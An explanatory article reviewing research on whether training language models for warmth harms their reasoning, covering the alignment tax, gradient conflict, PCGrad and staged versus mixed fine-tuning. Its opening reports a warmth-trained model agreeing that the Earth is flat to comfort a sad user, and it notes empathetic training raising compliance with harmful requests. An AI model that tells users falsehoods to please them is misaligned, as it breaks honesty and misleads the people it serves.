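# Does training social behaviour help or harm reasoning in language models? Evidence from gradient conflict and task affinity

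## What does training social behaviour involve, and what might it cost?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on a large amount of text (pretraining), then train it further to behave as an assistant (post-training). During post-training, many companies also try to make the model sound warm, respond with empathy, or work well with people. It is still unclear whether this training harms or improves the model's reasoning, and there is evidence on both sides.

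*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) gives an example in which a user says they have been feeling down about everything lately, asks whether the Earth is flat, and adds that they think it is. An ordinary model replies that there may be a misunderstanding and that the Earth is a sphere. A model trained for warmth says it is sorry the user feels that way, and agrees that the Earth is flat. A model could comfort the user and still correct them, as a good friend could. But people often soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect a relationship, and a model that learns from human text may learn that habit too.

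Reasoning here means working through several steps to a checkable answer, as in mathematics, logic or code. Recalling the shape of the Earth does not require it, so a model could become too willing to agree with users' false claims about the Earth's shape without getting worse at algebra.

### Dispositions and skills

A *social disposition* is a standing tendency in how a model treats the people it talks to, such as warmth, empathy or agreeableness. Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer good intentions. A *social skill* is the ability to reach goals with or against others, for example by negotiating a price or working out what a partner in a game believes but has not said. Using a skill leads to an outcome that somebody can check and usually takes several steps of inference, whereas a disposition affects every reply, including replies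 about arithmetic. The effect of negotiation practice therefore can't be safely inferred from an experiment on warmth.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives two answers to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt answer is to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warm answer calls the stress a normal reaction, then suggests doing one quick practice run and choosing the one or two points that matter most. Lambert presents the difference as one of style, but the advice also differs, because the warm answer suggests one rehearsal instead of several. This hints at how hard it is to change only the tone of an answer.

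### How a model learns a manner

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. To adjust them a developer needs a *loss*, a single number that is high when the model does badly on the training examples. For text, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. The *gradient* is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest. Training takes a small step the opposite way:

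$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. The formula has no term for any task other than the one that produced the loss.

In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) the developer supplies example answers and the model learns to reproduce them. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the loss as

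$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT} = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\beta}\,[\log \pi(y|x)]$$

where x is a prompt, y an example answer, π(y|x) the probability that the model gives to that answer, and π_β the source of the examples, which may be a human writer or another model. To make a model warmer in this way, a developer can take ordinary chatbot replies, have another model rewrite them in a warmer tone, and train on the rewrites.

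In *reinforcement learning* (RL) the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{RL} = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi}\,[A(x,y)\log \pi(y|x)]$$

The factor A, the advantage, is an answer's score relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Training makes an answer more likely when A is positive and less likely when it is negative. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. This suits qualities such as warmth, which are hard to define by a rule. For mathematics and code, a simple program can often score the answer by checking the result. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, call this kind of score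 a verifiable reward.

Data is *on-policy* when it comes from the model under training, as in RL. SFT usually relies on text from elsewhere, which affects its side effects. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, trying dozens of settings for each method, and tracked its scores on six unrelated benchmarks. With RL, those scores stayed nearly level while the new skill improved. When SFT reached similar skill, they fell substantially. Shenfeld and colleagues propose that a model learning from its own answers stays closer to where it started. They confirmed the importance of this closeness in a toy image task, where SFT on answers chosen to move the model as little as possible preserved even more of its earlier ability than RL did. An experimenter who trains warmth by SFT and negotiation by RL has therefore changed both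 the behaviour and the training method, and either could explain a difference in side effects.

Many experiments on social training also use *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. For a weight matrix W, the add-on is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA instead of W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An add-on of rank 8, whose thin matrices are 8 numbers wide, has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Training only the add-on takes less memory and computation, but freezing the original weights doesn't guarantee that the model's behaviour stays the same, because every answer now passes through the add-on too.

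### What the tests measure

Five benchmarks come up repeatedly in this research:

- MMLU tests broad knowledge with multiple-choice questions.
- GSM8K tests multi-step arithmetic with school-level word problems.
- MATH-500 tests harder mathematics with 500 competition-style problems.
- TruthfulQA tests resistance to common falsehoods with 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack.
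- TriviaQA tests recall of facts with trivia questions.

Only GSM8K and MATH-500 mainly test reasoning. A drop on TriviaQA may matter a lot to users, but it is weak evidence that a model has become worse at reasoning.

### The alignment tax: a short history

Researchers have a name for the capability that a model loses when developers train it to behave as they want: the *alignment tax*. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as a subtraction:

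$$\Delta_{tax} = \Phi(\theta_{pre}) - \Phi(\theta_{safe})$$

Φ is a model's score on a set of general tests, measured before and after safety training. The tax is positive if the score fell and negative if it rose. The founding work on the tax appeared between 2021 and 2023 and used models that current systems far surpass. It studied helpfulness and harmlessness, which are broader aims than warmth. Its concepts are still in use, but its measurements are out of date.

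In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic raised the worry that alignment might make models perform worse, which they called a "tax". They tested this with a mild intervention that involved no RL. They put fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant in front of the model's input, and in some runs trained the model to behave as if that prompt were always there. On two Python coding tests, the prompt made small models markedly worse but improved models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, where a model must predict the last word of a passage, they found a small drop in performance that hardly depended on model size.

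The first prominent example of losses from RLHF was OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, ran SFT on answers written by contractors, trained a reward model on the contractors' rankings, and then applied PPO, an RL algorithm. People much preferred the results, but after PPO the model did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension, common-sense sentence completion and translation from French. When the team mixed in training steps on ordinary pretraining text, the model recovered much of the loss and overtook GPT-3 on sentence completion.

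A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) also found that the effect depended on model size. Small models suffered severe alignment taxes, meaning lost performance, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters showed "alignment bonuses". These large models improved on tests without worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot), except TriviaQA, and held level on tests with them (few-shot). A footnote warned that studies confined to small models could mislead. The warning is still relevant because much academic work on social training uses models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

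*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad study of the alignment tax. It followed one 3-billion-parameter model through training. As the model's reward rose, its translation and reading comprehension scores kept falling, while its common-sense scores rose at first and fell later. A single test of common sense would therefore have shown either a gain or a loss, depending on when in training it was run.

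### What a fallen score can mean

All of these studies infer something about ability from a score, and that inference can go wrong. The InstructGPT results contain a good example. DROP is a reading test that calls for some counting and comparison. One passage lists the share of a city's population in each age band and the question asks which band comes second; the expected answer is "25 to 44". These are the scores of the largest models, on a scale from 0 to 100, from Ouyang and colleagues:

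| Model | Without worked examples | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 27.5 | 35.3 |
| After SFT | 15.8 | 35.9 |
| After SFT and PPO | 13.1 | 27.8 |
| After SFT and PPO with pretraining text mixed in | 15.2 | 33.3 |

SFT seems to have lowered the model's score by over two-fifths when the prompt contained no worked examples. With four solved passages in the prompt, the loss disappeared. The model could still do the task, so damage to that ability doesn't explain the drop.

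One candidate is a *changed format*, where the model still gives the right answer but in a form that scores lower. DROP's scorer measures word overlap with the expected answer. Under the usual formula, "People aged 25 to 44 came second" earns 0.6 instead of 1, because four of its seven words are surplus. A model that has learned to talk in full sentences will lose points this way even if it reads as well as before, and solved examples show it the terse style that scores well. Askell and colleagues found that formatting details changed accuracy on Lambada far more than their fourteen conversations did.

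In cases of *unused ability*, the model can still produce the right answer and does so in some situations, but gives a worse one in others. The flat-Earth reply is probably an example. Ibrahim and colleagues found that merely instructing a model to be warm can lower its accuracy, even though an instruction leaves the weights unchanged and so cannot erase an ability. A sad user who gets a wrong answer is still worse off, even if the model would have answered correctly had the user's mood been neutral.

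*Lost ability* means that training has changed the weights so that the model no longer solves the problem under any reasonable prompt. The PPO row is the better candidate, since its score remains 7.5 points lower even with worked examples. That gap does not prove lost ability, because the model could also have become worse at picking up a style from examples. Shenfeld and colleagues count any drop on older benchmarks as forgetting, a common practice that treats all three cases as lost ability.

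Fairly simple checks can distinguish a changed answer format, an unused ability and a lost ability. An experimenter can detect a changed format by reading a sample of the wrong answers, and an unused ability by asking the same question in neutral and in emotional wording. If the loss persists across different prompts and under a more lenient scorer, the model has probably lost ability. Only lost ability has to involve damage to what the network can compute.

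### Competition or mutual support

Some expect social training to harm reasoning because a model uses the same weights for both. A training step that lowers the loss on warm replies also changes parameters used for algebra, and nothing in the update rule protects the model's performance on algebra. Sun and colleagues make this argument about safety training. They say the gradient from the new objective may overlap with directions that support older abilities, so a step that improves safety also disturbs those abilities. They describe this as one of several causes, which also include the choice of data, badly specified objectives, poorly tuned refusals and the sensitivity of benchmarks.

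The harm could also come from the examples themselves. If human writing that sounds warm also tends to avoid contradicting people, a model trained on it will learn both. In that case, warmth itself would not be the cause, and better examples would remove the problem. Experiments on a related risk in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggest this explanation. Empathetic training made models more willing to comply with harmful requests because warmth and compliance occurred together in the data.

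Shared weights could also let social training improve reasoning, since practice at one task can help with another that uses some of the same computations. Lin and colleagues averaged a model's weights from before and after RLHF, and found that averaging the lower layers raised both the reward and the scores on language tasks. They take this as a sign that the tasks share basic features, such as good representations of words. Bai and colleagues applied RLHF in plain English to models already tuned on code, and the models' programming improved, presumably because they followed instructions better. Social skills may overlap with reasoning more directly. A negotiator has to infer what the other side wants, keep track of offers and plan several moves ahead, and a model that practises this may get better at other problems with many steps.

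If social training mainly competes with reasoning, scores should fall even on maths problems with no social content, and fall further as training continues. If it mainly supports reasoning, scores should rise on reasoning tasks that were absent from the training. Support is more plausible for social skills than for dispositions, since a kind tone gives a model little practice in inference, while the argument that social behaviour and reasoning compete for shared weights applies to both. Testing either prediction requires a *same-data control*, a second model tuned on the same conversations without the social change. Without this control, an experimenter may attribute to warmth an effect that any further training would have caused.

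## How can learning one task damage another in the same network?

A short calculation estimates how much a training step on warm replies can harm reasoning through the shared weights. Write L_r for the model's loss on reasoning problems, g_r for the gradient of that loss, and g_s for the gradient of the social loss. One step of social training moves the parameters from θ to θ − ηg_s. A Taylor expansion, which estimates a smooth function near a point from its slope and curvature there, gives the new reasoning loss:

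$$L_r(\theta - \eta g_s) \approx L_r(\theta) - \eta\, g_s \cdot g_r + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_s^\top H_r\, g_s$$

The term with g_s · g_r depends on how the two gradients line up. This inner product multiplies the gradients coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. If it is positive, the gradients point broadly the same way and the social step also lowers the reasoning loss. If it is negative, the minus sign in front makes the term positive and the reasoning loss rises, which researchers call *gradient conflict*. If it is zero, the gradients are orthogonal (at right angles) and the term vanishes.

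The last term depends on the curvature of the reasoning loss, given by the Hessian H_r. This matrix of second derivatives describes how quickly the slope changes as the parameters change. Near a minimum the loss curves upward, so the term is positive and raises the reasoning loss whichever way the gradients point.

### A worked example

Suppose a toy model with two parameters has g_r = (3, 1), g_s = (−1, 2) and η = 0.1. The inner product is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1. Dividing it by the lengths of the two gradients, √10 and √5, gives the cosine of the angle between them, about −0.14. Exact opposites have a cosine of −1, so this conflict is mild, but a training step on the social task still raises the reasoning loss by 0.1.

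Now let H_r = 4I, where I is the identity matrix, so that the reasoning loss curves upward equally in every direction. The squared length of g_s is 5, so the curvature term is (0.1²/2) × 4 × 5 = 0.1. In total, the step raises the reasoning loss by 0.2, half from conflict and half from curvature.

Taking smaller steps doesn't help if the developer takes more of them. With η = 0.05, the first step raises the reasoning loss by only 0.075. But because of curvature, that step also changes g_r from (3, 1) to (3.2, 0.6), and its inner product with g_s goes from −1 to −2. If g_s stays the same, the second step raises the loss by 0.125, and the total increase is again 0.2. Over many small steps, curvature appears as gradient conflict that grows during training.

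In the extreme case, the model is already at a minimum of its reasoning loss, so the reasoning gradient g_r is zero. An experimenter would measure no conflict, but almost any step would raise that loss because of its curvature.

The effect also depends on whether the developer trains on reasoning at the same time. In joint training, the step also includes −ηg_r, which on its own lowers the reasoning loss by about η‖g_r‖² = 1. If we ignore curvature, the conflict reduces this improvement to 0.9. So a conflict that damages reasoning when social training runs alone may only slow its progress in joint training. Most research on gradient conflict concerns joint training, also called *multi-task learning*, so it applies less directly to a model that learns mathematics first and warmth afterwards.

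### Three conditions for serious harm

The standard account of when conflict matters comes from Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. They write that conflicting gradients "are not detrimental on their own", because the average gradient is still the right direction for lowering the total loss. They expect serious trouble when three conditions coincide:

- **Conflicting gradients:** the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is negative.
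- **Unequal gradient sizes:** one gradient is much longer than the other. Yu and colleagues measure this with Φ = 2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²), which is 1 for equal lengths and approaches 0 as the lengths diverge.
- **High curvature:** the combined loss curves steeply upward along the combined gradient.

The longer gradient dominates the sum, so the step mostly follows that gradient's task. When curvature is high, that task gains less than the slope predicts and the other task loses more. In the worked example, Φ is about 0.94, so the gradients are nearly equal in length and only conflict and curvature are present. If one gradient were ten times longer than the other, Φ would be about 0.2.

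Yu and colleagues checked for these conditions while a simulated robot arm learned to reach for a target and press a button. Curvature stayed positive and grew. Until the arm began to master the second task, most steps with conflicting gradients also had the required mix of conflict and unequal gradient sizes. These results fit their account, but they cover only one pair of tasks and the first 100 training iterations.

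### Removing the conflict by projection

Their remedy, PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients), leaves the gradients alone when the inner product is zero or positive. When it is negative, PCGrad removes the part of each gradient that points against the other. For the social gradient the formula is

$$g_s' = g_s - \frac{g_s \cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

In the example, the fraction is −1/10, so g_s′ = (−1, 2) + 0.1 × (3, 1) = (−0.7, 2.1). Its inner product with g_r is −2.1 + 2.1 = 0, so the social update no longer harms reasoning to first order. The first-order fall in the social loss shrinks only from 0.5 to 0.49. In general, the projection reduces this fall by a share equal to the squared cosine between the two original gradients. That share is 2% in this mild conflict, but it would be 81% in a severe one with a cosine of −0.9.

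In joint training, PCGrad also projects g_r against g_s, then adds the two results. With more than two tasks, it works through the pairs in random order. Yu and colleagues prove that, for two tasks, one such step lowers the total loss at least as much as an ordinary step if the cosine is no greater than −Φ, the curvature is high enough and the step is large enough. The guarantee does not apply to the toy example, where the cosine is −0.14 and −Φ is −0.94, though projection might still do at least as well there.

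In their experiments on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, a single network failed to learn half of the skills with ordinary RL training, but learned all ten when the same algorithm used PCGrad. On an image benchmark split into 20 tasks, a shared network with PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for separate networks. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) still uses projection, applying it separately to each module of a language model.

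### Why orthogonal gradients are not enough

Projection removes little of the curvature harm. The squared length of g_s′ is 4.9, so the curvature term is (0.1²/2) × 4 × 4.9 = 0.098, barely less than before projection. The table compares how three social steps, all with η = 0.1, affect the reasoning loss.

| Social step | Direction used | Rise from alignment | Rise from curvature | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
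| Ordinary | (−1, 2) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Projected | (−0.7, 2.1) | 0 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| Projected, then first step of Adam | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

The last row comes from the way optimisers rescale gradients. Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. On the first step, this division leaves little more than the sign of each coordinate. Both (−1, 2) and (−0.7, 2.1) become (−1, 1), so the projection has no effect. The rescaling is less drastic on later steps, but it can still change a right angle into a different angle.

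A projection also goes out of date as the gradients change. After the projected step in the second row, g_r has changed to (3.28, 0.16), and its inner product with the projected direction (−0.7, 2.1) is −1.96. If a developer reused the projection without recomputing it, the update would conflict with g_r again after a single step.

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) develop a theory of why fine-tuning on harmless data, such as mathematics problems, can make a model more willing to answer dangerous requests. They assume that safe behaviour depends on a small set of directions in parameter space where curvature is sharp, and that the new task's gradient starts out almost orthogonal to them. A constant gradient would move the parameters in a straight line that largely avoids these directions, but the gradient changes as the parameters move, so their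 path bends. If it bends towards these directions, the distance travelled along them grows with the square of training time t, and the damage grows with the square of that distance. Early damage then grows as t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

The proof depends on those conditions, and the experiments tested only some of them. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, on seven datasets. They confirmed that curvature was concentrated in a few directions. When they trained all the weights, greater overlap between the weight changes and those directions was mostly associated with more harmful answers. They found no clear relation when they used LoRA. They did not measure the bending itself, because computing it still takes too much processing.

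Their theory is also about refusing harmful requests, and reasoning may be harder to damage. Springer and colleagues cite earlier work in which deleting a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safe behaviour, while deleting similar amounts elsewhere left its capabilities intact. Even for reasoning, though, a right angle measured at the start of training is weak evidence about the end.

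### Can a plain weighted sum do as well?

PCGrad belongs to a family of specialised optimisers that adjust the combined gradient at every step. The simpler approach is to choose a weight w before training and minimise a weighted sum of the losses:

$$L = w\,L_r + (1 - w)\,L_s$$

The two approaches are similar in that both add up weighted task gradients. In the worked example, full PCGrad gives the combined gradient (2.1, 3.5), which equals 1.1 g_r + 1.2 g_s. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) prove that PCGrad always reweights the task gradients in this way. Another specialised optimiser, MGDA, picks the shortest weighted average of the task gradients, as *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) explains. In the example, its weights are about 0.35 for reasoning and 0.65 for social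 behaviour. The practical dispute is therefore whether recomputing the weights at every step produces a better model than choosing them once.

Kurin and colleagues tested the simplest choice, equal weights. They compared it with PCGrad, MGDA and several other optimisers on four benchmarks:

- recognising two overlapping handwritten digits;
- labelling 40 attributes in photographs of celebrities (CelebA);
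- labelling objects and estimating depth in street scenes (Cityscapes);
- the robot-arm tasks that Yu and colleagues had used.

No specialised optimiser consistently beat the equal-weight sum of the task losses when that baseline was trained with the usual single-task aids. For images, these were dropout (randomly switching off units), a penalty on large weights, and stopping before the network overfits. For the robot arm, they were a larger store of past experience, a weight penalty and rescaled rewards.

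The plain sum of the task losses also performed on a par with PCGrad on the set of ten robot-arm tasks. Kurin and colleagues think earlier baselines had done badly because they lacked reward rescaling. On the set of 50 tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. Training on those 50 tasks took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad. On CelebA, PCGrad was roughly 35 times slower than the plain sum.

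Kurin and colleagues suggest that specialised optimisers often help by preventing overfitting. When they removed the usual safeguards against overfitting on CelebA, training on the plain sum of the task losses quickly brought every task's training loss close to its minimum, so conflict was not stopping the network from fitting the data. The network overfitted sooner than it did with specialised optimisers, but stopping training early made up the difference. They also tested a version of GradDrop, an optimiser that masks parts of the gradients where tasks disagree in sign. The version ignored the signs and performed almost as well, which is evidence against the idea that the benefit comes from resolving disagreement. Kurin and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation and accept that the plain sum may fall short in other settings.

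The evidence closest to language models comes from Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) at Google, in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* They trained a network to translate English into both French and one other language (Chinese, German or Romanian). They kept the network small, at 120 million parameters, to make interference worse and give the specialised optimisers a better chance of helping. For the weighted sum, they varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90% and tried six learning rates for each share, training 54 models per language pair.

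They then plotted the loss on one language against the loss on the other. The best models form a *Pareto front*, the set of trade-offs where no available model does better on one task without doing worse on the other. With French and Chinese, and with French and German, every specialised optimiser fell on the same curve as the weighted sums. These optimisers recompute their weights at each step, but in most runs the weights barely changed, so they behaved like fixed weights.

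The results differed for Romanian, which had only 610,000 training examples against 41 million for French. One mix, close to 30:70, was best for both languages on unseen text. The specialised optimisers settled near equal weights and generalised much worse. Xin and colleagues also point out that computing separate gradients cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. Using a similar amount of computation on a network four times as deep improved the trade-off between French and Chinese throughout.

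Xin and colleagues attribute the gains reported in many earlier papers to poorly tuned baselines. On CelebA, published error rates for MGDA alone ranged from 8.25% to 10.82%. In the team's own runs, the learning rate and the weight penalty affected results far more than the choice of optimiser.

The weighted sum needs more tuning in some studies than in others. Kurin and colleagues did well with equal weights on street scenes, but Xin and colleagues got most of their best street-scene models by giving object labelling less than a fifth of the weight. *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger effect on a three-task version. Compared with separate networks, equal weights made performance 10.6% worse on average, while the best of 20 searched weightings made it 1.4% better. Good weightings tended to give the tasks gradients of similar size. Reweighting a loss changes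 the size of its gradient but not its direction, so removing conflict cannot explain that improvement.

The case for specialised optimisers such as PCGrad is stronger when searching for good task weights is impractical. A developer with 40 tasks cannot try every combination of weights, and PCGrad adds no settings of its own to tune. With one social objective and one reasoning objective, there is only one weight to choose, so a search is much easier.

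### Trade-offs that a weighted sum cannot reach

A theorem supports Xin and colleagues, but only for convex (bowl-shaped) losses. For these, a weighted sum of the task losses can reach any point on the Pareto front, given the right weights. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so Xin and colleagues left open whether weighted sums miss some points when training them.

Minimising a weighted sum of two losses can rule out a legitimate compromise between them. Suppose model A has a reasoning loss of 1 and a social loss of 5, model B has 5 and 1, and model C has 3.5 and 3.5. C is a legitimate compromise because neither A nor B beats it on both losses. But for any weights that add up to 1, either A or B has a weighted loss of 3 or less, while C always has 3.5, so a developer who minimises the weighted sum will never choose C.

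Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) prove in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that such gaps occur even in very simple networks, with one shared layer, one output layer per task and no non-linear steps. If the shared layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks, the network can fit every task as well as possible at the same time. If it is narrower, the achievable results form several curved surfaces. A balanced compromise can lie in a valley where these surfaces meet, and no weighting of the task losses can reach it.

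In the narrowest networks, where the shared layer has width one, weighted sums of the task losses can reach the whole front, under some technical assumptions, if and only if no two tasks' best possible predictions are negatively correlated after flipping the signs of all predictions for some of the tasks, if needed. In a simple random model, the probability that this condition holds shrinks very quickly as tasks are added.

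One experiment illustrated the problem with a network that predicted three forces in a robot arm through a shared layer of width one. Across 100,000 random weightings of the three tasks, the results clustered near the corners and edges of the Pareto front, where one or two tasks do well at the expense of the rest. MGDA and a faster variant found balanced solutions in the middle of the front.

Hu and colleagues object that the convex theorem cannot explain why weighted sums work so well in real networks. They say they do not aim to refute Xin and colleagues, whose experiments they consider valuable. Hu and colleagues' own theory covers only linear networks in which every task has the same inputs, and only the narrowest and widest of those with too little capacity.

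With exactly two tasks, changing one sign always removes a negative correlation, so weighted sums reach every compromise in these linear networks. With three or more tasks, they can miss some. A developer balancing only warmth and mathematics may therefore never encounter this problem, but one who also includes code might. It is unknown whether either result holds for large language models.

### Does less conflict mean a better model?

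Conflict between two tasks is easy to establish by computing the inner product of their gradients. The evidence that projecting this conflict away improves the finished model is much weaker.

Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) tested the link between conflict and accuracy in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* They trained each of three image-recognition tasks alongside many randomly chosen sets of other tasks, which varied the amount of conflict. More conflict was associated with worse signs during training, such as a more sharply curved loss, but had almost no correlation with accuracy on new images. For one task, recognising kinds of fish, the companion tasks that caused the most conflict also produced the highest accuracy. Networks with the same training loss could also differ in test accuracy from early in training, depending on which tasks they had learned together.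 A method that only helps a network reach a lower training loss would not remove that difference.

In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) measured gradient conflict throughout training. Very frequent conflict usually went with a poor model, but below that level the frequency of conflict did not reliably track model quality. Conflicts often became more common late in training while the loss kept falling. When they trained a network to recognise objects in six styles of image, the specialised optimiser PCGrad averaged 42.8% accuracy, compared with 46.8% for equal weights and 48.0% for tuned weights. Royer and colleagues note that specialised optimisers were not designed for that kind of problem. On CelebA, the methods performed about equally well.

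None of these studies examined a language model that undergoes social training after it has learned to reason. In that setting, no reasoning gradient offsets the harm, so conflict could matter more than it does in joint training. A direct test would reduce the conflict gradually while keeping everything else fixed. *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* (2026) describes a way to do this for models that both interpret and generate images. The method subtracts from one gradient a fraction α of its component along the other. In the worked example, α = 0.5 would halve the inner product from −1 to −0.5. If conflict causes the damage, reasoning scores should improve as α rises from 0 to 1.

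Projection can only help when gradients conflict, and *PiKE* (2025) reports that conflict is rare in large-scale language-model training. When two gradients are nearly orthogonal, PCGrad subtracts almost nothing. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) shows that its update is then practically the same as the plain sum of the two gradients, and any imbalance in their sizes remains.

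## How much of this damage occurs in large language models?

*PiKE* reports that gradient conflict is rare, based on measurements of two models during pretraining. One had 1 billion parameters and was trained on text in six languages. The cosine between two languages' gradients started high, fell over time and seldom went below −0.1. The other had 750 million parameters and was trained on six kinds of English text, and its cosines stayed mostly positive. Even a cosine of −0.1 would slow joint training only slightly.

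Model size may matter too. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, pretrained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters and added to the text an artificial task of deciding which of two tokens comes first in a made-up order. To study interference, they inserted 100 examples of the task every 100 batches and compared its gradient with the gradient from ordinary text. The cosine between the two gradients was 0.10 ± 0.09 at 20 million parameters and about 0.00008 ± 0.02 at 1 billion, where the gradients were almost exactly at right angles.

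The figure for the small model is positive, so ordinary text did not consistently oppose the rare task. The similarity varied widely from batch to batch, which Huang and colleagues attribute to random collisions. They explain the difference between model sizes by competition for neurons. A small model never finishes learning the common tasks, so those tasks keep producing large gradients that overwrite what it has just learned about a rare one. A larger model learns the common tasks well enough for their gradients to shrink, so it retains what it learned about the rare task until it sees more examples. The gradient measurements cover only selected neurons in the first layer, but the explanation is consistent with the models' behaviour, since only the larger ones learned the rarest tasks.

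During pretraining, a model keeps training on every kind of text. If a developer then fine-tunes the finished model only on warm replies, small gradients on mathematics are weak evidence that its mathematical performance will hold up, because the curvature term in the Taylor expansion of the mathematics loss can still be large.

### Training in stages

The fullest comparison of training in stages with training on a mixture comes from Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*. They started from a model with 1.5 billion parameters that already wrote out long solutions, and trained it on mathematics, science, code and logic puzzles. In mixed training, examples of all four arrived together. In staged training, the model finished one subject before it started the next. These are its accuracies in per cent, with LoRA add-ons:

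| Training | Maths | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| Mixed SFT | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| Staged SFT | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| Mixed RL | 85.2 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 15.7 |
| Staged RL | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |

Staged SFT lowered the scores by 23.1% on average, while staged RL raised them by 24.9%. Both figures are relative to the starting score, so the collapse in logic scores carries a lot of weight. Excluding logic, the average drop under staged SFT is about 7%.

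The 22-point drop in logic is also odd, because the model trained on logic last, after mathematics, science and code, in that order. If new skills had simply overwritten old ones, logic would have been spared. SFT on mathematics alone cut the logic score to 15, and SFT on science alone cut it to 10. The early stages had probably done the damage, and the logic stage failed to repair it, although SFT on logic alone raised the original model's score to 35.

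Averaged over the four subjects, SFT on a single subject raised scores on that subject by 4.0 points and lowered scores on the others by 5.1. RL raised both, by 6.8 and 2.3 points respectively. The damage from SFT depended heavily on the training data. Training on science lowered scores on the other subjects by an average of 11.0 points, and training on mathematics lowered them by 8.5. Training on logic lowered them by only 1.1, and training on code raised them slightly.

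Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on six benchmarks with all the weights trainable, and added a 7-billion-parameter model. Staged SFT lowered the smaller model's average by 8.3 points and the larger model's by 11.7, while staged RL raised them by 10.2 and 7.5 points. Large models are protected from interference in pretraining, but that protection did not extend to the 7-billion-parameter model during staged SFT.

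Mixed SFT, however, improved the two models by 5.2 and 4.7 points. One network can therefore learn all four subjects under SFT, provided that training keeps including all of them. This may be the study's most useful result for social dispositions, because developers often add warmth in a separate stage.

The comparison between SFT and RL is less well controlled. In SFT, the model copied long solutions from stronger models, while in RL it worked mostly on different sets of problems. The learning rate for SFT was also more than three times that for RL.

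### Why RL might interfere less

Zhu and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common RL algorithm for reasoning. For each prompt the model writes a group of G answers, 16 in these experiments, and a program gives each answer a reward r. The advantage of answer k is

$$\hat{A}_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The advantages in a group always add up to zero. Now let S_k be the direction in parameter space that raises the log probability of answer k fastest. The update follows the average of these directions, each multiplied by its advantage. We can split every S_k into the group's mean direction S̄ and a remainder δ_k:

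$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_k \hat{A}_k S_k = \frac{1}{G}\,\bar{S}\sum_k \hat{A}_k + \frac{1}{G}\sum_k \hat{A}_k\,\delta_k = \frac{1}{G}\sum_k \hat{A}_k\,\delta_k$$

The mean direction disappears, and the model learns only from the differences between its answers.

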